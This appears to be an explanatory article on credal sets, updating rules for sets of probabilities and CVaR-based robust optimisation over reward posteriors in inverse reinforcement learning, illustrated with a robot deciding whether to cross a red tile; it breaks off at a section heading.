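# Credal sets and robust reward posteriors in machine learning: how the updating rule shapes behaviour and cost

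## Sets of distributions and posteriors over rewards

A machine learning system facing uncertainty usually acts on a single probability distribution over outcomes or a single guess at what its user wants. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, which has roots in statistics and philosophy, the system instead holds a set of distributions without ranking them. In robust imitation learning, it holds a probability distribution over many possible goals and gives extra weight to the cases that would turn out badly. Researchers have used these ideas in image and medical classifiers, robots that learn from demonstrations, and training methods for language models.

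A robot watches a person walk through a room with a white floor, going around its single red tile. The robot has to get through the same room, and its shortest route crosses that tile. The tile may be harmful, or the person may have had no reason to step on it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, built a small simulated version of this problem, a grid of white and red cells with one demonstration that stays on white. The demonstration is evidence of some preference for white over red, but it leaves open how bad red is, and the demonstrator never visits the part of the grid where crossing red would be a useful shortcut.

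The robot's uncertainty about the tile is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might be equally unsure about both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while they have no way to learn the result of the toss in advance. The paper describes two ways for a learner to represent epistemic uncertainty, as a set of candidates or as a probability distribution over candidates.

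### Choosing with a set of distributions

Setting the demonstration aside, suppose the robot's designers will say only that the chance that the tile is harmless lies between 25% and 75%. The distributions in that range form a credal set, a set of probability distributions that the robot treats as all plausible. Credal sets are usually closed (the end points belong to the set) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens the set to a committee, with one opinion per member. No member carries more weight than another, which distinguishes a credal set from a probability distribution over probabilities.

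Suppose crossing the tile is worth 1 if the tile is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, while going around is worth 0.4 either way. The lower expectation of an option is its smallest expected value over all distributions in the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. These are 0.25 and 0.75 for crossing, and both are 0.4 for going around. Maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation, so the robot goes around. If the designers knew nothing and included every distribution in the set, an option's lower expectation would be the value of its worst possible outcome.

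A robot with one distribution could also go around, but a set of distributions can support preferences that no single distribution can. The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution supports both preferences if the bettor maximises expected value, because the first needs red to be more probable than blue and the second needs the reverse. Maximin supports both because it ranks each bet by its lowest expected value over all the possible proportions. For a prize of 1, that value is 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" against 1/3 for "not blue".

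Maximin usually returns one option, but two other rules, E-admissibility and maximality, may keep several. E-admissibility keeps an option if it is best under at least one member of the set. Maximality keeps an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every member. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that these two rules always agree when there are only two options. In this example, both rules keep both options, since crossing is better when the chance of harmlessness is above 40% and going around is better when it is below.

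They differ when there is a third option. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with three gambles whose payoffs fit the tile case. The robot could also stop and cordon off the tile, which is worth 1 if the tile is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.

| Option | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
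| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross | 0.25 | 0.75 | rejects | keeps | keeps |
| Cordon off | 0.25 | 0.75 | rejects | keeps | keeps |
| Go around | 0.40 | 0.40 | keeps | rejects | keeps |

Maximin picks only the cautious detour, which is also the only option that E-admissibility rules out. Whatever the true chance is, either crossing or cordoning off is worth at least 0.5, so the detour is never best. Maximality still keeps it because neither alternative is better under every distribution in the set.

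Troffaes gives an argument against maximality that also applies here. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between crossing and cordoning off gets an expected value of 0.5 under every member of the set, compared with 0.4 for the detour. If the robot can randomise, maximality rules out the detour too, and maximin switches to the coin toss. In general, as Schervish and colleagues explain, E-admissibility and maximality coincide when the credal set is closed and convex and every mixture of options is itself an option, so part of the disagreement between the rules depends on which options the robot has.

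The rules also respond differently to information. Under E-admissibility and maximality, shrinking the credal set never adds options to the list and often removes some, so the list's length roughly indicates how much the robot has yet to learn. Maximin lacks this property and typically selects a single option even in complete ignorance. A longer list is useful when the robot can refuse, wait or ask a person, because it gives a reason to do so. A robot that must act at once needs another way to choose from the list.

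The decision rules also differ in how much computation they require. If there are finitely many outcomes and finitely many linear constraints define the credal set, each lower expectation can be computed by solving a linear program, a standard and tractable kind of optimisation problem. Maximin requires one linear program per option. By Troffaes's count, maximality over n options requires n² − n of them, while E-admissibility requires n somewhat larger ones.

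### Rewards, policies and returns

A real walk through a room takes many steps, and the usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (say, the robot's position), actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. Brown and colleagues use γ = 0.95 in their grid, so a penalty ten steps away counts for about 60% of an immediate one.

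That grid also has a simple reward function, with one number for white cells and one for red. The return of a route is the discounted count of visits to each colour, multiplied by that colour's number and added together. Those two numbers are all the robot does not know about the task.

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that explains given behaviour. Usually more than one reward function fits. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show a four-state process in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same policy. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited demonstrations, and that having a limited number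 adds more.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir respond to the ambiguity by keeping a probability distribution over reward functions. It begins with a prior, which can be flat over some range or can encode a hunch, for instance that most states matter very little and a few are goals. Next comes a model of the demonstrator. Write Q(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, under a given reward function R. The Boltzmann likelihood of seeing the demonstrator take action a is

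P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s. The model treats the demonstrator's choices as independent of one another once R is fixed, so the likelihood of a whole demonstration is a product of such terms. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into a reward posterior, the distribution over reward functions after the data.

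The coefficient β represents how rational the demonstrator is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely and the demonstration carries no information, while at very large β the demonstrator almost never errs. Suppose the person in the room could either cross the tile or go around it, with the payoffs used above. At β = 1 the person goes around with probability 0.60 if the tile is harmful and 0.35 if it is harmless, so a robot that starts at even odds and sees the person go around ends up 63% sure of harm. At β = 5 those probabilities become 0.88 and 0.05, and the same robot ends up 95% sure. The prior and the demonstration are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the person's competence, which the designer normally has to supply.

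Nobody can write the posterior down exactly except in special cases. The original method draws samples from it by a random walk through the space of reward functions (Markov chain Monte Carlo). The walk needs only the ratio of posterior densities at two points, which avoids computing a difficult normalising constant. The slow step is solving the planning problem to get Q-values for each candidate reward function. The robot ends up with a list of sampled reward functions. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 for the red-and-white grid and gave each a probability of 1/2,000.

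Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a fixed policy, the expected return over a posterior on rewards equals the return under the mean reward function, because return is linear in the rewards. A robot that maximises expected return can therefore plan using only the posterior mean, so its uncertainty about the rewards does not make it more careful. It treats a tile with a 50% chance of a penalty of 10, and otherwise no penalty, the same as a tile with a certain penalty of 5. The spread of the posterior can affect behaviour only through the objective or through a decision to gather more data.

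### The bad tail of a posterior

Two measures from finance describe the worst outcomes. Value at risk is the threshold that marks off the worst fraction of cases, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within that fraction. Suppose the robot has five equally probable sampled reward functions. It calculates the return of two routes under each function and sorts each route's returns from worst to best.

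| Route | Returns under the five samples | Mean | Value at risk, worst 40% | CVaR, worst 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over the tile | −10, −2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Around the tile | −3, −2, 0, 1, 1 | −0.6 | −2 | −2.5 |

The worst 40% of five samples is the lowest two. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gives a method for sorted samples under which value at risk is the better of those two and CVaR, which the paper calls "expected shortfall", is their average. The paper states both as losses, so its signs are reversed. The route over the tile has the higher mean. Both routes have the same value at risk, because it ignores how far below the threshold the worst case falls. CVaR includes the −10, so it is higher for the route around the tile.

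A second definition of CVaR also works when the tail includes only part of a sample's probability. For the worst fraction q of cases, CVaR is the maximum over σ of σ minus the average shortfall below σ divided by q. For the route over the tile, σ = −2 gives the maximum. Only the −10 sample falls below it, by 8, so the average shortfall over all five samples is 8/5 = 1.6, and CVaR is −2 − 1.6/0.4 = −6, as before.

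Papers label the fraction differently. Brown and colleagues write α = 0.95 for the worst 5%, whereas Bajgar and colleagues write 0.1 for the worst 10%.

### Two designs that look alike

A robot with a credal set and a robot that optimises CVaR over a posterior both consider many candidates and focus on the bad ones. They are even more alike mathematically, because CVaR can be rewritten as a worst case over a set of distributions. However, they handle data differently.

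In the first design, the robot keeps a set of distributions and updates the whole set. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution that gave the observation nonzero probability and keeps all the results. With β = 1, seeing the person go around shifts the range for the probability that the tile is harmless from 25–75% to 16–64%. The lower expectations are then 0.16 for crossing, 0.36 for cordoning off and 0.40 for going around, so under maximin the robot goes around.

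In the second design, the robot updates a single prior by Bayes' rule and is cautious only when choosing an action. From even prior odds, the same observation leaves a 37% chance that the tile is harmless. If the robot maximised expected value, it would cordon the tile off, for an expected value of 0.63. If it instead maximises CVaR over the worst 10% and may not randomise, both gambles are worth 0, so it goes around. The change of objective leaves the 37% unchanged. The method of Brown and colleagues works this way. It maximises λ times the mean return plus (1 − λ) times the CVaR, and it accepts a posterior from any source. On their grid, with the same 2,000 samples throughout, the policy for λ = 1 cuts through red cells, while the policy for λ = 0 avoids them entirely in the variant that scores returns relative to the demonstrator's.

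After one demonstration, both robots walk around the tile, so an observer would need more data to tell them apart. If a second person also goes around, the first robot's range falls to 10–51%, the lower expectation of cordoning off the tile becomes 0.49, and the robot switches to that. The second robot keeps walking around until it has seen six detours, when the harmless case becomes rare enough to fill less than 60% of its tail. The first robot would not always switch sooner. If it had started from a range of 1–99%, it would have needed to see eight detours before switching.

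The updating rule and the decision rule are separate choices, and changing either can change what the robot does. The standard updating rule keeps every prior, but other rules drop priors that gave the data low probability. At the extreme, the robot could keep only the prior that gave the first detour the highest probability, which is the one that initially gave "harmless" a probability of 25%.

| What the robot keeps after one detour | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
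| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every prior, updated (harmless: 16–64%) | go around | cross or cordon off | all three options |
| Only the best-predicting prior, updated (harmless: 16%) | cordon off | cordon off | cordon off |

The data and the updating rule are the same across the top row, so only the decision rule determines whether the robot has one, two or three options left. Within the maximin column, changing which priors the robot keeps changes the result from a detour to a cordon. The robot in the second row, which discarded its other priors, is also never undecided, although it saw exactly the same single detour as the robot in the top row.

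## What proofs show about the updating rules

One rule for updating a credal set keeps every prior, and another keeps only the prior that best predicted the data. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed other rules and proved what each one implies, mostly in problems small enough to check by hand.

In a variant of the tile problem with simple numbers, the designers put the probability that the tile is harmful between 0.1 and 0.6. They assume that a demonstrator avoids a harmful tile with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.3, since people sometimes walk around things for no reason. The robot then sees one person avoid the tile.

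### Five rules for one observation

Full Bayesian updating, the standard rule, conditions each prior P in the credal set C on the observed event E, giving P(· | E). It drops any prior with P(E) = 0, meaning one that gave E zero probability beforehand. If p is the prior probability of harm, the posterior is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)), which simplifies to 3p / (1 + 2p). This rises with p, so the robot needs to update only the two end points of its range, which moves from 0.1–0.6 to 0.25–0.82.

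Maximum-likelihood updating, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied in 1993, keeps only the priors with the largest P(E) and applies Bayes' rule to those. In this example, a prior p gives an avoidance the probability 0.3 + 0.6p, which ranges from 0.36 at the lowest prior to 0.66 at the highest. The rule therefore keeps only p = 0.6, and the robot's posterior is the single number 0.82.

Threshold updating lies between these two. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) keeps a prior if its P(E) is at least ρ times the largest P(E) in the set, so ρ = 0 gives full Bayesian updating and ρ = 1 gives maximum likelihood. With ρ = 0.7, P(E) must be at least 0.7 × 0.66 = 0.462. This excludes priors below 0.27, and the rest give a range of 0.53–0.82. Any ρ below about 0.55 would keep every prior, because the lowest probability that any prior gave the avoidance was 55% of the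 highest.

Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes another intermediate rule, which shrinks the set of priors instead of cutting it. The rule moves every prior a fraction α of the way towards the maximum-likelihood priors, then applies Bayes' rule. With only one unknown number, as here, the two intermediate rules differ only in how the designer sets the parameter. With more outcomes, they can keep different priors. In Kovach's example with balls of three colours, Cheng's rule drops a prior that gave the observation a probability of 0.80 and keeps one that gave it 0.65. Threshold updating can never do this, because if it keeps a prior, it also keeps every prior that gave the observation an equal or higher probability.

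| Rule | Priors after selection | Probability of harm after one avoidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Bayesian | 0.10–0.60 | 0.25–0.82 |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.7 | 0.27–0.60 | 0.53–0.82 |
| Relative maximum likelihood, α = 0.5 | 0.35–0.60 | 0.62–0.82 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Dempster-Shafer conditioning starts from a belief function, which spreads weight over groups of outcomes as well as single ones. Weight on a group represents evidence that the truth lies in that group, without indicating where. When the robot learns E, it moves each group's weight to the part of the group inside E, drops the weight of groups wholly outside E, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) compares this rule with full Bayesian updating. In full Bayesian updating, the new upper probability of an outcome A is the largest value of P(A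 and E) / P(E) over the set of priors. In Dempster-Shafer conditioning, it is the largest P(A and E) divided by the largest P(E), and the two maxima may come from different priors.

The Dempster-Shafer and maximum-likelihood rules coincide when the credal set is the core of a convex capacity (Cheng, 2021, *Extended Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Choquet Beliefs*). The capacity ν assigns each event A its lower probability ν(A). It is convex if ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B, and its core is the set of all distributions that give each event A a probability of at least ν(A).

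The tile example fails this test. The event "the demonstrator avoids the tile" has lower probability 0.36, and the event "the demonstrator errs" (crosses a harmful tile or avoids a harmless one) has lower probability 0.18. The lower probability that at least one of these happens is 0.37, and the lower probability that both happen is 0.12. These add up to 0.49, less than the required 0.54 (the sum of 0.36 and 0.18), so no belief function represents the set exactly. Applying the Dempster-Shafer formula to these numbers still gives a range of 0.59–0.82, while maximum likelihood gives only 0.82. Gong and Meng cite Judea Pearl's observation that belief functions often cannot express knowledge that comes as conditional probabilities. A demonstrator model is that kind of knowledge, so a designer working on inverse reinforcement learning cannot assume that the two rules agree.

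Infra-Bayesian updating attaches an extra number to each member of the set. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a member as a pair (μ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, possibly scaled up or down, and b is an offset. The value of a payoff function f under the pair is μ(f) + b, and the lower expectation is the smallest such value over the set. After observing E, the robot restricts μ to the outcomes in E and adds to b whatever the other outcomes would have contributed:

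(μ, b) → (μ · 1[E], b + μ(g · 1[not E])),

where 1[E] is 1 on outcomes in E and 0 elsewhere, and g is the payoff in the outcomes that did not happen. The robot then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. If the set has a single member, this reduces to Bayes' rule. Otherwise the result depends on g, so the tile example has no infra-Bayesian answer until someone specifies what the robot would have earned had the demonstrator crossed.

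### Learning from no opinion at all

If the designers allow every prior probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, the robot never learns anything under full Bayesian updating. Each avoidance triples the odds of harm, so k avoidances multiply them by 3^k. For any probability t in that range, the set includes a prior whose odds are t/(1 − t) divided by 3^k, and k avoidances raise that prior to exactly t. The range is therefore still everything between 0 and 1 after a thousand avoidances. Peter Walley proved a general version of this result in 1991, and Gong and Meng prove that full Bayesian updating cannot narrow a completely uninformative interval, however strong the data.

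A wide range that stops short of 0 and 1 causes much less trouble. If the lowest prior is 0.1, four avoidances raise the lower end of the range to 0.9. If it is 0.001, nine are enough, and if it is one in a million, fifteen. A very cautious lower bound therefore requires only modestly more avoidances, unless it is 0, in which case no number of them will raise it.

Dropping priors also gets the robot out of ignorance, sometimes too quickly. If the range includes 0 and 1, one avoidance narrows it to 0.79–1 with a threshold of 0.7. Under maximum-likelihood updating, only the prior p = 1 survives, so the robot is certain of harm after seeing one person avoid the tile once. If that person then crosses the tile ten times, a robot that carried forward only the surviving prior is still certain of harm, while a robot that returns to the original set and applies the rule to all eleven observations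 together becomes certain that the tile is harmless.

Walley's own remedy was to start with a near-ignorance set, which is slightly short of complete ignorance. Suppose the robot is estimating the share θ of users who dislike red tiles. A near-ignorance set is a set of distributions over θ that allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the next user dislikes red tiles, but is informative about some other functions of θ, such as how mixed the users are. Full Bayesian updating on such a set allows learning when the robot observes each user's taste directly, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model that some credal classifiers use.

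*Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proved that this remedy usually fails when the robot sees only a noisy sign of each user's taste. Let f be any continuous function of θ with maximum f_max, and suppose the upper expectation of f before the data is f_max. If the likelihood of the data is continuous and strictly positive around every point where f reaches its maximum, the upper expectation after the data is still f_max. The same holds for the lower expectation and the minimum. So if the likelihood is continuous and positive for every θ, and the lower and upper expectations of f start at its minimum and maximum, the data leave both unchanged.

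An upper expectation of f_max requires the set to contain priors that put almost all their weight very close to the maximum, and for each such prior, another that is more extreme. Updating on data changes the relative weight of two regions by at most the ratio of their likelihoods. That ratio is finite when the likelihood at the maximum is positive, so the set always contains a prior extreme enough that its posterior still puts almost all its weight near the maximum. More data raise the ratio, but the set also contains priors extreme enough for the higher ratio.

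Piatti and colleagues apply the theorem to a medical test with small rates of false positives and false negatives. Because the test can err in both directions, every result has nonzero probability under every θ, including a positive when nobody in the population is ill (θ = 0). A near-ignorant doctor therefore learns nothing about whether the next patient is ill, however many results she sees and however small the error rates are. If the test never errs, a single positive rules out θ = 0 and the doctor can begin to learn. A doctor with one ordinary prior would hardly notice the difference between no errors and one error in a billion.

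A demonstration is an imperfect test of this kind because the Boltzmann likelihood gives every action a positive probability at any finite β, so even someone who hates red tiles might step on one. A robot that began near-ignorant about users' tastes and updated every prior could therefore watch demonstrations forever without learning what to expect from the next user. Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians should look for priors that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance.

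### A plan that does not survive the evidence

How an updating rule treats the discarded possibilities matters even when the robot learns something definite. Ellsberg's urn can be adapted to a cleaning robot in a building with 90 users. Thirty of them care about clean floors, and the other 60 care about either noise or speed, in unknown proportion. A user picked at random calls the robot, which will find out whether this user cares about speed. If so, the robot runs a fixed fast programme and earns a payoff c between 0 and 1. If not, it must prioritise either floors or noise, and it earns 1 if its choice matches what the user cares about and 0 otherwise. The robot may not randomise.

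Let n be the share of users who care about noise, anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Before the user calls, the plan to serve floors is worth 1/3 + c(2/3 − n), which is 1/3 in the worst case. The plan to serve noise is worth n + c(2/3 − n), which is 2c/3 in the worst case. A maximin robot therefore plans to serve floors if c is below 1/2 and noise if c is above 1/2. A high c favours noise because if few users care about noise, many must care about speed, and the plan gets a high value from them too.

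The robot now learns that its user does not care about speed. Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of floors is (1/3) / (1/3 + n), where n is the prior probability of noise. This ranges from 1/3 to 1, so the probability of noise ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are 1/3 for floors and 0 for noise, so the robot serves floors. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the prior under which nobody cares about speed, which gives floors 1/3 and noise 2/3, so the robot serves noise. Dempster-Shafer updating gives the same answer, because the belief function puts weight 1/3 on floors and 2/3 on the group "noise or speed", and the 2/3 moves to noise. Under threshold updating, the robot serves floors if ρ is below 1/2 and noise if it is above.

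| Payoff c in the speed case | Plan before the call (worst cases: floors, noise) | Full Bayesian | Maximum likelihood and Dempster-Shafer | Infra-Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | floors (0.33, 0) | floors | noise, a reversal | floors |
| 0.25 | floors (0.33, 0.17) | floors | noise, a reversal | floors |
| 0.75 | noise (0.33, 0.50) | floors, a reversal | noise | noise |
| 1 | noise (0.33, 0.67) | floors, a reversal | noise | noise |

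Each reversal is a case of dynamic inconsistency. The robot prefers one plan before the observation and another after it, although it foresaw the observation.

A cleverer way to select priors would not help. Once the robot knows that the user does not care about speed, c has no effect on any payoff it can still receive. A rule that builds the new set from only the old set and the observation gives the same set at c = 0 and at c = 1, so the robot makes the same choice in both cases. The best plan differs between the two cases, so the robot must depart from it in one of them unless it ends up indifferent. Economists use the term consequentialism for the requirement that ruled-out outcomes not affect later choices. Maximin, consequentialism and dynamic consistency cannot all hold in this example.

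The axioms behind the two extreme rules show how much consistency each retains. Cesaltina Pires proved in 2002 that full Bayesian updating corresponds to the following condition, as restated in Cheng's paper on relative maximum likelihood. If an option is worth a sure amount x after the agent learns that event E has occurred, then a plan that pays the option inside E and x outside it must have been worth x beforehand. Gilboa and Schmeidler's condition for maximum-likelihood updating replaces the x paid outside E with the best possible payoff. They interpret the rule as a kind of disappointment, in which the agent judges its options as if it had just missed the best outcome. Cheng shows that their condition can fail when the credal set is not the core of a convex capacity. In Cheng's three-state example, maximum-likelihood updating violates the condition when the payoff outside E is 1 but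 satisfies it when that payoff is 2.

### Carrying the lost branch forward

Under infra-Bayesian updating, the robot uses the payoff that the ruled-out branch would actually have brought. In the building with 90 users, the prior with noise share n becomes a measure with weight 1/3 on floors and n on noise, plus an offset of c(2/3 − n). Serving floors is then worth 1/3 + c(2/3 − n), and serving noise n + c(2/3 − n). These expressions are the same as before the call, so their worst cases are too, and the robot follows its plan at every c.

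Rescaling changes the numbers without changing their order. A payoff of 1 whenever the user does not care about speed has a worst-case value of (1 + 2c)/3, offset included, and dividing by this gives 1/(1 + 2c) for floors and 2c/(1 + 2c) for noise. At c = 1 these are 1/3 and 2/3, exactly the Dempster-Shafer probabilities. The match is general. If every ruled-out outcome pays the best payoff, 1, the infra-Bayesian lower expectation of a bet on A becomes

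[ν(A or not E) − ν(not E)] / [1 − ν(not E)],

which is the Dempster-Shafer formula that Cheng gives for convex capacities. If every ruled-out outcome pays 0, it becomes ν(A and E) / ν(E). That is the geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed as an alternative to Dempster's. A robot using either rule behaves like an infra-Bayesian one whose designer has fixed the value of the lost branch in advance.

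Consistency requires the robot to know what it would have earned, under its own policy, in situations that did not arise. It also makes the robot's beliefs depend on its goals, because two robots with the same priors and the same data hold different credal sets if their payoffs differ. Someone who accepts consequentialism will object that the robot in the building chooses between floors and noise based on a fast programme it now knows it will not run. A defender can reply that the robot chose the plan while the fast programme was still possible, and that a robot that predictably abandons its plans does worse by its own earlier standard.

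The update is easy to compute in small problems. Aryal and colleagues point out that it is linear before rescaling, so it creates no new corner points, and a program needs to store only the corners that can affect a lower expectation. Their implementation handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, including small bandit problems.

### Paying not to look

Full Bayesian updating can also leave the robot knowing less than before, whatever it observes. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) give an example in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that can be adapted to the tile. The robot knows that the probability of the tile being harmful is exactly 2/3. A lamp beside the tile may be on or off, and the robot has no idea how the lamp relates to the tile. The robot must label the tile harmful or harmless and earns 1 for a correct label. This time it may toss a coin to choose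 the label.

Before the robot looks at the lamp, its best plan is to label the tile harmful whatever the lamp shows, which is worth 2/3 under every distribution in the set. Suppose it then sees that the lamp is on. The set includes distributions in which a lit lamp always means harm and others in which it never does, so the probability of harm now ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if the lamp is off. In both cases the maximin choice is to toss a coin, which is worth 1/2. A robot that foresees this would give up as much as 1/6 of the prize to keep the lamp covered, even though there is no charge for looking. If the tile were harmful with probability 0.99, the loss from looking would be 0.49. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, an earlier paper by Grünwald and Halpern, highlights this case, in which ignoring the observation does much better than using it.

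Statisticians call this widening "dilation". It occurs when, for every possible observation, the updated range of probabilities for an event contains the earlier range and is wider. The wide range is a defensible description of what the robot knows, because the figure of 2/3 holds for lit and unlit tiles taken together and the robot does not know how the two kinds differ. The harm comes from combining that range with maximin.

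Grünwald and Halpern explain the damage by treating the decision as a game against a bookmaker who picks the distribution. If the bookmaker has to pick before anyone sees the lamp, the agent's best strategy is its original plan, both before and after looking. If the bookmaker may pick after seeing the lamp, the agent's best strategy is to update every prior and then apply maximin. An agent can be worse off for learning something in this second game because the observation also helps the bookmaker, possibly more than it helps the agent. Most applications have no bookmaker, so a designer has to decide which kind of adversary the robot is guarding against. If nature settled the relation between lamp and tile before the robot arrived, the first game is the better model, but full Bayesian updating with maximin solves the second.

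The two games have compatible solutions if the credal set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by combining one member's probabilities for the observations with, for each observation, any member's updated distribution. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for a rectangular set, every choice rule that is maximin after the observation is also maximin before it. The converse also holds if every prior gives every observation positive probability. Kovach adds that full Bayesian, threshold and maximum-likelihood updating all give the same result on a rectangular set.

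A designer can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but these additions may contradict what the designer knew. In the lamp example, the enlarged set contains every distribution, so it no longer reflects the figure of 2/3. In the building with 90 users, the enlarged set allows the share who care about floors to be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the designer counted exactly 30 such users. The robot would then plan to serve floors at every c and never change its plan. It becomes consistent by being as pessimistic before the observation as it would have been afterwards.

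The infra-Bayesian robot avoids the problem without enlarging the set. If it planned to label the tile harmful whether or not the lamp was lit, then after it sees a lit lamp, the offset records what that label would have earned with the lamp off. Before rescaling, sticking to the plan is still worth 2/3 in the worst case, and switching to a coin toss is worth 1/3. In general, a robot that can plan to ignore an observation, and will follow that plan, is never worse off for making the observation.

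### Bets, order and lost priors

Dempster-Shafer and maximum-likelihood updating also leave the tile at 2/3 whatever the lamp shows, which counts in their favour. Gong and Meng use the three prisoners puzzle to show how the same approach goes wrong. One of prisoners A, B and C will be paroled, each with probability 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not be paroled. If A is to be paroled, the guard may name either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. If the guard names B, full Bayesian updating gives A a chance of parole anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster-Shafer conditioning raises it to exactly 1/2, which assumes that a guard free to choose would always name B. The same rule also gives 1/2 if the guard names C, but this assumes that the guard would always name C, and the two assumptions cannot both be true.

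A bettor can exploit the jump. Before the guard speaks, the chance that A does not get parole is 2/3, so A should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 in that case. After hearing either name, A should be willing to pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if A does get parole. Together the tickets cost 1.05 and pay exactly 1, so A loses 0.05 for certain. Maximum-likelihood updating leads to the same loss, because the credal set meets the condition under which the two rules agree. Full Bayesian updating avoids the loss, but whichever name the guard gives, A's chance of parole dilates from 1/3 to a range around 1/3.

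The order of the evidence can also matter. Kovach gives an example with four states whose probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 − β, 1/4 + 2β and 1/4 − β, with β unknown between 0 and 1/8. Someone using maximum likelihood who first hears that the fourth state is ruled out concludes that β is 1/8. If they then hear that the third is ruled out, they give the first state a probability of 2/3. Someone who hears both facts together concludes that β is 0 and gives the first state 1/2. The early inference discards priors that later evidence would have favoured. Among Kovach's rules, only full Bayesian updating is sure to avoid this effect for every credal set, though Dempster-Shafer conditioning is also independent of order. A robot can avoid it under any threshold by going back to the original set at each update, but it must then store that set and all its data.

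Grove and Halpern (2009) looked for axioms that would single out full Bayesian updating in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*. Two axioms are enough for a single distribution: the evidence must receive probability 1, and describing the outcomes in finer or coarser terms must make no difference. They needed seven for sets of distributions, including one that requires the result not to depend on the order of updates and one that requires the robot to update each distribution without regard to the others. The latter excludes maximum likelihood by definition. Another axiom, which they do not find especially compelling, limits how far the probability of an unlikely event may rise. They think it plausible that other rules, including maximum likelihood, suit some circumstances. The theorem is therefore useful mainly as a list of what a designer gives up by discarding priors from the set.

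A more practical argument for full Bayesian updating is that it never discards a correct prior. Suppose the tile comes from a batch in which 20% of tiles are harmful. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot drops the prior of 0.2 as soon as it sees an avoidance, which happens 42% of the time with tiles from that batch. The argument against full Bayesian updating is that it gives a prior that predicted the evidence badly the same standing as one that predicted it well. The worst prior then determines the lower expectation, and so the robot's choice.

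*Is Shafer General Bayes?* (Black, 2013) raises two further difficulties for Dempster-Shafer conditioning. Belief functions cannot represent some simple credal sets, such as the one for two independent flips of two different coins when all that is known is that neither coin favours tails. Different credal sets can also have the same belief function even though they support different decisions. Belief functions are also computationally demanding, because they need a value for every set of outcomes, and 20 outcomes form more than a million sets.

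An intermediate threshold can produce a preference that neither full Bayesian nor maximum-likelihood updating produces. In another of Kovach's examples, an agent learns that a ball is red or blue. Under both of those rules it is indifferent between betting on the two colours, but with a threshold of 1/2 it strictly prefers red. The threshold removes the priors most favourable to blue and leaves those most favourable to red, so the lower probability of red rises from 0.25 to 0.30 while that of blue stays at 0.25. Kovach proves that a higher threshold never makes the agent more averse to uncertainty after an observation, but no theorem establishes the right value of the threshold, ρ, which in Kovach's model is specific to the agent and may vary between events.

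## What proofs show about optimising the tail of a posterior

A robot that keeps a single posterior over reward functions and maximises CVaR acts exactly like a maximin agent that rebuilds its credal set around that posterior after every observation. The robot therefore doesn't avoid the choice between updating rules, even though it has no priors to drop. Its implicit credal set determines how quickly its caution fades and explains why its plans can reverse.

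### The set behind a tail average

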